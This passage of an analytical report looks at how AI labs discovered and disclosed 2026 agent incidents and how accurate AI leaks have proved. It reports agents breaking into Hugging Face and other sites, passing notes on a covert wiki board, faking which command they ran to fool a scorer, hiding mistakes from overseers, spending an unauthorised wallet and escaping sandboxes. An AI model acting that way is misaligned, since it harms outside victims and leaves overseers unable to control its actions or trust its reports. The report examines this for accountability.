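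Nine days is also a generous figure because it leaves out earlier warnings. People at OpenAI had seen the message board in late May and again in June, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand what it meant. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The company had much of the information it needed, but it was spread among people who had not put it together. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

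OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but outsiders cannot test this, and it is easier to catch an incident after studying it for a month.

### Six accounts of the same event

OpenAI (2026) gave its first account on July 21, writing that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally." This referred to activity in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face discovered the break-in to its systems, and OpenAI needed its help to connect the two. Many readers would have taken the statement to mean that OpenAI had caught its agents breaking into Hugging Face. The statement was defensible, since the post credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its side. But the post left out the dates, which would have shown that OpenAI's alert came three days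 after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in publicly.

Later accounts filled in much of what was missing.

| Account | Main addition | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | An AI agent system had broken in | Whose agents they were |
| OpenAI, July 21 | OpenAI's models were responsible | The dates, and the misbehavior since May |
| Hugging Face, late July | A detailed timeline of the attack, with evidence from its systems | Events inside OpenAI |
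| OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, August 5 | The message board, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and how OpenAI made the connection | Independent evidence |
| OpenAI's technical report, August 26 | The warnings that staff had seen in May and June | The instructions OpenAI gave the agents |
| METR and Redwood Research, August 26 | The number of agents involved and their reasons | Nearly everything before July 7 or after July 13 |

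Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to publish a detailed timeline. Willison (2026) linked to it on July 28, when OpenAI had still not fully explained how its agents had escaped. A day later, Fortune (2026) relied on it for the exact dates of the attack and noted that other key dates were still missing. The timeline also showed that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. Whenever an agent issued a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result, which made the agents look less reckless.

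OpenAI's talk moved the start of the story back two months. Willison reconstructed the sequence from the video in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). His timeline begins with a training run on May 7 and includes the July 20 call in which Hugging Face explained that it had already replaced the credentials. It omits the team that noticed the message board in May and the June 27 alert, both of which OpenAI acknowledged three weeks later. It dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to July 16, while the technical report gives July 17. The discrepancy is minor, but it shows that even a lab's own dates can differ between accounts.

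OpenAI also had to clarify its description of the models. On July 21 it blamed the Hugging Face breach on GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model," a description that Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated the same day. "Pre-release" suggested that OpenAI planned to release the model. A week later OpenAI said that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

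The August report revealed that on July 19, agents running a model related to Astra, OpenAI's next model, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. This was a separate model with different later training, and it had not attacked Hugging Face, so the July statement was accurate. But the statement's narrow wording could lead a reader to think that neither Astra nor any related model was involved in the incidents.

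The biggest correction was to the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had broken in to steal the test answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. They feared that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags and fail them for cheating. Most of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

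The agents were wrong about the scorer, which made no such check in OpenAI's version of the test. OpenAI agreed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as METR's report, that most of the agents already had the right flag and that their efforts had not improved their scores. But OpenAI's technical report, also published that day, described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

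An agent that learns how to fool the scorer is harder to catch afterwards than one that steals the answers, which matters for safety. METR found that agents had developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small examples of this. The agents usually seemed to be trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

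METR's investigators also found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main message board, and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026), a summary by Redwood's member of the team, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. The research prototype did most of the rest. OpenAI's first post named Sol but left the prototype unnamed, so outsiders could easily have assigned Sol a larger role.

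These are among the best outside findings about any AI incident, but OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Three investigators spent six days at its offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to address questions and gaps they had raised. They relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. The scope excluded assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, judging how well it had investigated, and checking OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication.

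METR can support or correct OpenAI's account of what the agents did during the main week of the attack, but readers have to take OpenAI's word for what its staff knew in May and June. Parts of what OpenAI says about this earlier period are more credible because they reflect badly on the company, particularly its disclosure of the June 27 decision to let the test continue.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI also did not publish the instructions its researchers had given the agents and did not respond when she asked about them. ExploitGym comes with standard instructions that a lab can change. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits.

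### The German wiki

Hugging Face had a security team, detailed logs and a reason to disclose the incident publicly. The next outside system involved was DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language programming wiki that anyone could edit.

According to tbreak, agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on May 11 and first succeeded on May 24. They made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, where they exchanged answers to the questions OpenAI had set them and ways to get around its restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups and told one another where to find them. The moderator could see that something was wrong, but the news did not spread further.

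Researchers working with Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found the pages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. They shared their report with Reuters, which broke the story on September 4 in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

The researchers had no access to OpenAI's internal information, so they had to infer who was responsible for the edits. The edits came too fast for people to have made them. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly. A prankster could have chosen the names, and thousands of other companies use Microsoft's cloud, but the staff visits would have been hard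 to arrange. OpenAI soon confirmed the researchers' conclusion.

Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, when some investigators wanted to look into a wider pattern of agent activity. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation of the incident. The denial doesn't cover whether anyone else at the company did, and the public has no documents that would settle the question.

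It is also unclear when OpenAI first knew. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities tied to OpenAI, which the researchers read as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at OpenAI knew by about July. But Reuters describes employees' visits as coming after the episode, which would fit a later discovery. When OpenAI confirmed the incident, it did not say what it had known or when it had learned of it, and it did not immediately answer Satter's question about why it had waited until Reuters published.

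OpenAI gave two explanations. The first was that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. That is reasonable, but OpenAI could have published a separate report. The second was that it had treated Hugging Face as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure, and the wiki as another example of misalignment. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

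The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* considers the distinction real but points out that OpenAI had already signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets reporting deadlines. After becoming aware of an incident, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Those reports go to regulators, not the public, and a wiki full of agents' notes doesn't clearly fit either category.

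The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so European officials may have known about the wiki before Reuters did. American legislators probably did not know that early. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company refused to answer.

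The agents also used sites other than the wiki. On September 9 Satter and Seetharaman reported, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, that six separate individuals or groups had looked for more. They searched other sites for text or usernames that matched the German pages, or for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. One investigator counted 18 further sites and Nightingale's team counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to had found more than ten. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008 and link-shortening services run by two universities.

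Outsiders found all this in five days once they knew what to look for. OpenAI, which had the agents' own records, did not directly answer when Reuters asked how many sites there were. It replied that it had found no other activity matching the "severity or scale" of the Hugging Face incident, much as it had said in July. As far as anyone outside can tell, that was true both times. It is also an example of filtered evidence, since a company can say the same thing about any number of incidents as long as each is less serious than the worst one.

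The people affected were not necessarily told either. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five of the other wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

### OpenAI's disclosure page

OpenAI published the promised framework on September 17, along with a page listing incidents. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to include. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered the recent events.

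The first six reports described behavior that outsiders would rarely discover. A version of Astra in training left notes 27 times telling itself that it did not have to be subservient. GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about concealing mistakes from the person overseeing it. In other cases, one model invented earnings figures for a county in California, and another uploaded a file so that it could cite the file as a source.

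By October 16 the page listed 19 incidents. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reports that most occurred in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. She dates the earliest to January, although OpenAI had traced one recurring kind of fabrication to October 2025.

OpenAI had added four incidents that week, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September. It rated two as critical. In one, the agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, though its written reasoning repeatedly included doubts about whether this was ethical. OpenAI did not name the site, so outsiders can't ask the agency whether it noticed or when OpenAI told it. In a case OpenAI did not rate as critical, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and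 spent money from it to finish a task.

The encouraging explanation for these long delays is that, after July, OpenAI used improved monitoring to search old records of training and tests, and so found old incidents. Without that search, the public would probably never have heard of the wallet. But the written reasoning in which the agents debated whether they were allowed to do something had been in OpenAI's logs for months, and nobody had read it.

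### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic made its first disclosure of this kind on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission, which may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. By September 9 it had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

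The setup was partly to blame, since a model has some excuse for attacking targets it believes are simulated. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. Another case, not among the four, came from UK government testers.

Anthropic disclosed more on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

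In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Although they had the tip, they had no way to know that an AI had written it until Anthropic told them.

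Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins. CNN reported Meta's in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The number of incidents acknowledged is a poor way to rank the four labs, because a lab that tests its agents more, or searches its records more thoroughly, will have more to report. OpenAI's 19 reports cover notes that models left for themselves, so a lab that discloses only break-ins would have a shorter list even if its models behaved just as badly.

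### Discovery and disclosure lags

Only a few incidents have dates precise enough to separate the two lags.

| Incident | Event | Lab learned | Public learned | Discovery lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 21 | 9 days | 1 day |
| Message board inside OpenAI | May 12 | About May 26 (one team) | August 5 | About 2 weeks | About 10 weeks |
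| German wiki | May 24 | August or earlier | September 4 | Unknown | At least several weeks |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | Mid-October | 10 to 14 weeks | 2 to 6 weeks |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Unknown | October 9 | Unknown | Unknown; 10 to 14 weeks in total |

The Hugging Face attack was the most serious incident and became public fastest. This may be because OpenAI gives priority to serious incidents. But OpenAI also had less choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and called in the police, and it held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. By the time OpenAI understood what had happened, it had little left to decide except whether to disclose its role itself or leave that to others.

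The most recent incident on OpenAI's page in mid-October was from October 6, when an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. The public learned of the incident within ten days. That may be a great improvement, since OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. However, a page published in mid-October can only include October incidents with short lags, and any that OpenAI takes three months to notice will not appear until January.

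The same problem affects the whole table. Incidents that no one has discovered have no measured delay, so the true average delay is longer than the measured one.

### Not knowing, not telling and telling late

For nine days after July 11, OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it did not learn about the wallet until September. Better monitoring would have helped, as would a quicker way for outsiders who notice strange traffic to find out whose agents are behind it.

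The wiki is the clearest case of a lab withholding what it knew. OpenAI's leadership had the information for weeks and released it only after a news story. Its argument about missing standards explains why no procedure forced it to publish, but not why it didn't tell the man who hosted the site or the members of Congress who had asked.

The message board is harder to classify because understanding of it was uneven within OpenAI. One team knew about it in late May and responders knew in June, but the people who could have acted on the information apparently did not understand it until July 20, after the attack. If a regulator had asked OpenAI's executives in June whether agents were communicating without permission, they might honestly have said no. The delay after July 20 was more ordinary, as OpenAI investigated for about two weeks before describing the message board in public.

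Most of the incidents on the disclosure page went undiscovered for a long time and were then disclosed after a shorter but still considerable delay. Anthropic's police tip seems to fit this pattern, although the available dates don't show how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed.

The labs gave similar explanations, saying they had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do and had misjudged how well their tests were sealed off. OpenAI adds that its public products have protections that would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. If so, customers face less risk than these stories suggest. But the labs' explanation also means the most dangerous behavior happens in the part of the company that customers and outside testers can't see.

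### Why the public hears mostly about outside victims

An agent that attacks another company leaves evidence on computers the lab does not control. The victim can investigate, warn its users and call the police, and usually has no reason to protect the lab. An agent that deceives its grader or writes itself a rebellious note leaves evidence only in the lab's own records.

Suppose that out of 100 incidents, ten reach an outside victim and 90 stay inside the lab. If the public hears about eight of the ten but only one in 20 of the rest, it will learn of 12 or 13 incidents, nearly two-thirds of them with an outside victim. Someone who relied on the news would think that most incidents have an outside victim, and would greatly underestimate how often agents misbehave. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's first six reports fit this pattern. At least three describe incidents that left no trace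 an outsider could have found: the two sets of notes and a message board on the company's own software service.

Some victims are also much more likely than others to be heard. Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 events and publish a technical history. DseWiki's moderator deleted pages by hand, and the owners of several other small sites did not answer when Reuters contacted them. The wiki agents happened to write in public, in plain text, often under names that mentioned OpenAI. If they had quietly copied data from the same sites instead, the investigators would have had almost nothing to search for.

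## How leaks have compared with what was later confirmed

The public learns about unreleased models, disappointing training runs, private finances and agent misbehavior that happens entirely inside a lab's own systems only if the lab publishes the information or an insider talks. Labs often publish enough later to check a leak. The best-known leaks in major newspapers mostly described something real, but they were less reliable about dates, and readers often drew the wrong conclusion from them.

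### Four kinds of leak

Documents that a lab exposes by accident are the easiest to check. Information about Claude Mythos became public this way on March 26, 2026. According to the technology company Digital Applied, Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was developing the model. Five days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, by leaving a debugging file in a public download. Thousands of developers analyzed the 512,000 lines of code, and they could check that it was genuine by comparing it with the product.

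Journalism based on unnamed insiders is harder to judge. The reporter knows who is talking, and usually an editor does too, but readers don't. Readers can compare the story with later releases, the company's reply and reporting based on different sources. Claims about which models exist usually get checked eventually, but claims about what executives were thinking may never be.

Some social media accounts specialize in the names and release dates of new models. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes how a rumor spreads. It might start with "leo," who has more than 34,000 followers and whom Axios considers reliable. "Chubby," who has over 130,000, picks it up, an investor or writer adds some speculation, and soon many people are discussing it. A few accounts offer evidence that others can examine. Tibor Blaho finds unreleased features by reverse engineering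 existing software, and anyone with the same skills can repeat his work. Names and dates are also easy to check against what the lab releases and when.

A company can also plant information and let it pass for a leak. John Martellaro, a former marketing manager at Apple, wrote in 2010 that executives there would ask staff to mention a fact to a friendly reporter by phone, never by email. Readers can't tell these approved disclosures from real leaks. There is little public evidence that AI labs do the same, though competent planting would leave little evidence.

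Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that WIRED reported the existence of a new Anthropic safety test one day before the company published the results. An employee may have leaked the information, or Anthropic may have briefed WIRED in advance, and only someone involved could say which.

### Twelve leaks and what happened next

The table compares some well-known leaks and rumors with later facts.

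| What people heard | When | What came out later | Delay | What was wrong or remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters | 2021–22 | OpenAI's chief executive dismissed the rumor | None confirmed | Almost certainly the number, though OpenAI never published the real one |
| OpenAI's Q* project could solve math problems | November 2023 | OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 | 10 months | The claim that Q* contributed to Sam Altman's firing |
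| An OpenAI system had broken a common form of encryption | November 2023 | Nothing | None confirmed | Apparently everything |
| OpenAI would release Orion by December | October 2024 | Orion came out as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 | 4 months | The date |
| Larger models were bringing smaller gains | November 2024 | GPT-4.5 did worse at math than a smaller reasoning model | 3½ months | The popular conclusion that AI had stalled |
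| DeepSeek would release R2 by early May | February 2025 | DeepSeek updated R1 in late May | None confirmed | The date, and perhaps the plan |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $3 billion | May 2025 | Anthropic published figures consistent with this | 3 months | Nothing apparent |
| Anthropic had a model called Mythos | March 2026 | Anthropic confirmed it and then published a system card | 12 days to the card | Nothing important |
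| OpenAI had a model called GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | OpenAI released it | Short | The meaning of other names that appeared with it |
| OpenAI had found more agents escaping | July 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged three more incidents | Days | How far the wider problem had spread |
| Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | Anthropic published its system card on September 1 | Weeks at most | Nothing apparent |
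| Anthropic had finished Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3 | August 2026 | Nothing | None confirmed | Whether any of it was true |

The Q* story shows how a leak can be partly right. On November 22, 2023, five days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some staff saw the project, Q*, as a possible breakthrough, although it could only do grade-school math. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and had not seen the letter. The Verge soon quoted another unnamed source who said the board had never received it.

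In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the Q* project Strawberry. Two months later the company released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. It solved 74 percent of the problems on a difficult math exam for high school students, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. Reuters had been right that OpenAI was making unusual progress in math, although the link between Q* and o1 rests mainly on later press reports.

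The Reuters story got something right about the technology, but its suggestion that Q* helped bring about Altman's firing was probably wrong. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which found that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not led to the board's decision. The finding isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had an interest in it and did not publish the full review.

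### The slowdown that was only half true

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) recounts that many articles then declared that AI had hit a wall. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall."

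The insiders seem to have been right about Orion. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it scored 37 percent on the math exam, compared with 74 percent for o1 and 87 percent for o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason. Making models larger was no longer the fastest way to improve them, at least in subjects like math.

But Altman was right too. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, about six weeks after the first reports of a slowdown. Lovely notes that o3 scored nearly 72 percent on a test of real programming problems, up from a best score of 4.4 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI's index later showed that progress had sped up in 2024, months before the press began reporting a slowdown.

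The reporters' sources may have known only about the disappointing project. Even if they also knew about the lab's other research, readers couldn't judge that research from a story about a training run that went badly. The Orion leaks were accurate, but forecasters who cut their estimates for all of AI because of them made a large mistake. They would have done better to cut their estimates for one method and wait for evidence about the alternatives before changing the rest.

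### Leaked plans and leaked accounts

Plans can change after they leak, so a truthful source can still mislead readers about the future. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to release a model code-named Orion by December. Altman called this "fake news," and OpenAI said it had no plans to release Orion that year. The model came out in February 2025, so the denial was correct about the date, but anyone who took "fake news" to mean that Orion didn't exist was wrong.

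Reuters reported in February 2025 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had planned to release its R2 model in early May but now wanted to release it sooner. DeepSeek had not released R2 by the end of May, though it updated its existing R1 model that month. The three people who spoke to Reuters may have described the plan correctly, but readers can't tell whether DeepSeek canceled the plan or never had it.

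Leaked numbers are easier to check than other leaked claims. Reuters, citing two people, reported in May 2025 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $3 billion. In September the company announced that the figure had been about $1 billion at the beginning of the year and over $5 billion by August. The leaked figure falls between the two, which supports it, though Anthropic's own account of its finances was equally flattering.

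A stricter check became possible in 2026, when Anthropic filed accounts with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Companies can face lawsuits and penalties for false statements in such a filing. But annualized revenue is not directly comparable with the revenue in accounts, because it is usually one recent month's sales multiplied by 12, while accounts record the sales a company made over a period. If Anthropic's annualized revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $1 billion to $5 billion in eight months, its actual revenue in those months was only about $1.7 billion. Someone who expected to see $5 billion in the accounts would wrongly conclude that the earlier figure was false.

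### Accidents and rumors in 2026

Anthropic published its official account of Mythos, *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), on April 7, 12 days after the leak. Staff had been using the model for at least six weeks by then, so the leak gave the public less than a third of the head start that employees had. The system card also contained several errors, which Anthropic listed and corrected the next day, something that rarely happens with leaked drafts. One error was a quotation attributed to Mythos that came from a different model.

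Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that a menu in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, briefly exposed GPT-5.5 to some customers, along with other unreleased models with names such as "arcanine" and "glacier-alpha." Some developers tested GPT-5.5 before it disappeared. OpenAI later announced the model, as Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* confirms. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from the other names, since a lab can give several code names to one model or build a model that it never sells.

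In late July, unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI had found more cases of agents escaping their intended limits during tests. By July 31, Euronews (2026) was reporting that OpenAI had acknowledged three additional incidents. According to CTech, one of the sources also said that none of the agents were believed to have left OpenAI's own network. That may have been true of those cases, but other OpenAI agents had been editing a German wiki since May.

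Axios reported two rumors about Anthropic in one article. Some people had noticed signs that the company was testing a successor to Fable 5, and guessed it was Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, confirmed their guess. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, had theorized that Anthropic had already trained Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3.

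Nothing has confirmed Patel's theory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, discusses unreleased models and refers to one only as "Model 2." That is consistent with Anthropic having something it did not want to name, but a similar number does not confirm the theory. Some accounts soon shared Patel's theory with siren emojis as if it were news.

### Hoaxes and empty promises

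Shortly after the Q* story broke, an anonymous document on the message board 4chan claimed that an OpenAI system had broken AES-192, a common form of encryption. It looked like an internal letter and used plausible technical language, but nobody has produced evidence that it was genuine. A real leak makes this kind of forgery easier because the forger can refer to a project that people already believe exists.

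Before GPT-4 was released, a rumor spread that it would have 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The rumor came partly from a 2021 comment by the head of a chip company who had talked to OpenAI. People then shared a chart that showed GPT-4 as an enormous circle next to a tiny one for GPT-3. OpenAI's Sam Altman dismissed the number in January 2023 and warned that people were "begging to be disappointed." OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but most later estimates are below two trillion parameters.

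In August 2024, an anonymous account that put strawberries in its posts repeatedly said that OpenAI was about to release its reasoning model. Altman replied to one of the posts, which many people took as a sign that the account had inside information. OpenAI didn't release the model, o1, until September 12. The account was right that something was coming, but Reuters had already reported that in July.

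Altman's reply shows why planted information is hard to define. He revealed nothing and may just have been joking. But he drew attention to an account that was advertising his next product, and OpenAI's credibility didn't suffer when the dates proved wrong.

### Why people overrate leakers

People remember the leaks that came true. News stories about a new model often mention who predicted it, but hardly anyone writes a story when a predicted release date passes without a model. Leakers can also delete their mistakes. The table above includes only leaks that were famous enough to remember, so its share of successes doesn't show how reliable leaks are in general.

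Vague predictions also succeed by luck. Suppose three leading labs each release a new model every two months on average, at random times. Someone with no inside information who announces that "something big is coming this week" will be right about 29 percent of the time, or about 78 percent if they say "this month." An account that makes such a prediction every week will soon have been right several times.

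Another bias makes leaks look less accurate than they are, because a lab may never release the model that a leak describes. If an employee had told a reporter in June 2026 about the research prototype that later attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had no reason to confirm it, and the story might have looked like a false rumor about a product. The public knows the prototype existed only because of the attack. An unconfirmed leak about an internal model is therefore weaker evidence that a source is unreliable than a leaked release date that turns out to be wrong.

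The website AppleTrack used to rate leakers of Apple product news by the share of their claims that came true. AI has no well-known equivalent, so claims that an account is "reliable" generally rest on its followers' impressions. A useful scoreboard would save each claim when the leaker makes it, set a deadline for it and count vague claims as misses. It would also give more credit for surprising claims than for safe ones.

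Readers can better test leakers who state probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A leaker who is 90 percent sure of each of ten releases and gets five right scores 0.41, while someone who gave each release a 50 percent chance would score 0.25. The leaker may know more than the person who said 50 percent, but is so overconfident that readers would do better to ignore the stated probabilities.

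### Tens of thousands of incidents

On September 26, 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic" (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). That number was much larger than any the labs had disclosed, and the sources said it could still grow considerably.

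The article describes a broader range of behavior than its headline, which called these "security incidents" and so suggests tens of thousands of break-ins. The incidents included attempts to escape a sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running an agent, as well as getting around safeguards, creating message boards and avoiding monitors. Some of the attempts failed, and some occurred in tests where the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

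The number spread quickly. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) linked it to calls for government action, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, described a trickle of incidents turning into a flood. Neither provided a separate count, so all three articles amount to one source for this claim.

Mills also reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs, citing the system card Anthropic had published that week. Anthropic emphasized that the tests were adversarial and that the model could not complete the task without escaping.

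A small rate can still produce a large count if there are enough test runs. Mills's sources said that labs carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. At 1.5 percent, 300,000 runs would produce 4,500 attempts, and a lab would need about 1.3 million runs to reach 20,000. But the count in the Axios report covers two companies, many models and several kinds of misbehavior, so it could easily exceed the number of escape attempts by one model.

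Multiplying 1.5 percent by all of a lab's test runs would be wrong, though, because the rate describes what Opus 5.5 did when escape was the only way to finish. In most runs, a model can do what its user wants without breaking any rules. The rates that Anthropic and others have published for Claude models vary greatly with the situation.

| Situation | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
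| Opus 5.5, tasks it could not finish inside the sandbox | Attempts to escape | 1.5% of runs |
| Recent Claude models in deliberately weak sandboxes | Reaching outside | 21–32% of scenarios |
| The same tests | Misusing what they found outside | 0.6–1.6% of scenarios |
| Mythos 5 in a UK government hacking test | Actions beyond what the test allowed | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Opus 5 in use by Anthropic's staff | Attempts to get around restrictions or reach a service illegitimately | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |

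The results for weak sandboxes come from the test that WIRED had reported early. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), Anthropic's researchers gave models routine work and placed something useful just outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. The escape rate was high partly because the researchers had made escape tempting. They reduced the rate by up to 96 percent with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model.

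Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the British test, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its hacking safeguards. By contrast, the low rate for Opus 5 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) comes from employees' ordinary work.

The units also differ. A completion is a single response, while a run can include hundreds of them. If each completion has a 0.01 percent chance of containing an attempt, about 2 percent of runs with 200 completions will contain at least one. Because Anthropic counted completions rather than runs, Opus 5's rate looks lower next to the others than it otherwise would.

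Suppose a lab carries out a million test runs. In 20,000 of them, the model can't finish the task without escaping, and it tries to escape in 1.5 percent of those runs. In the rest, it tries once in 10,000 runs. The lab will record about 400 attempts, whereas applying the 1.5 percent rate to all million runs would give 15,000. If the lab then adds 50,000 runs of a test like Siren, in which the model reaches outside a quarter of the time, the count rises by 12,500, although the model hasn't changed.

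Labs were adding such tests, which is another reason not to rank them by their counts. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic broadened its alignment testing for the model to include impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

Anthropic's search of its own records provides a rough check on the most alarming interpretation of the 1.5 percent figure. After discovering the break-ins it disclosed in July and September, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the first scan flagged. That interpretation would have predicted about seven million escape attempts in the transcripts. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as severe.

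Anthropic's search doesn't refute the Axios report, because it looked for serious cases in which a model had reached real systems, and a failed attempt to get around a monitor wouldn't qualify. Anthropic also relied on its own model to review the transcripts, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents. Most likely, misbehavior was very common in tests that invited it, but serious harm in the outside world was rare.

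Some of the report's other claims were better supported. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI is unlikely to have done that over a few harmless incidents. But neither the pause nor anything else the companies told Axios confirmed the count. To interpret it, outsiders would need to know how many runs of each kind the labs had done, what they counted as an incident, and how many of the attempts succeeded.

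### Staff who think models are unsafe to release

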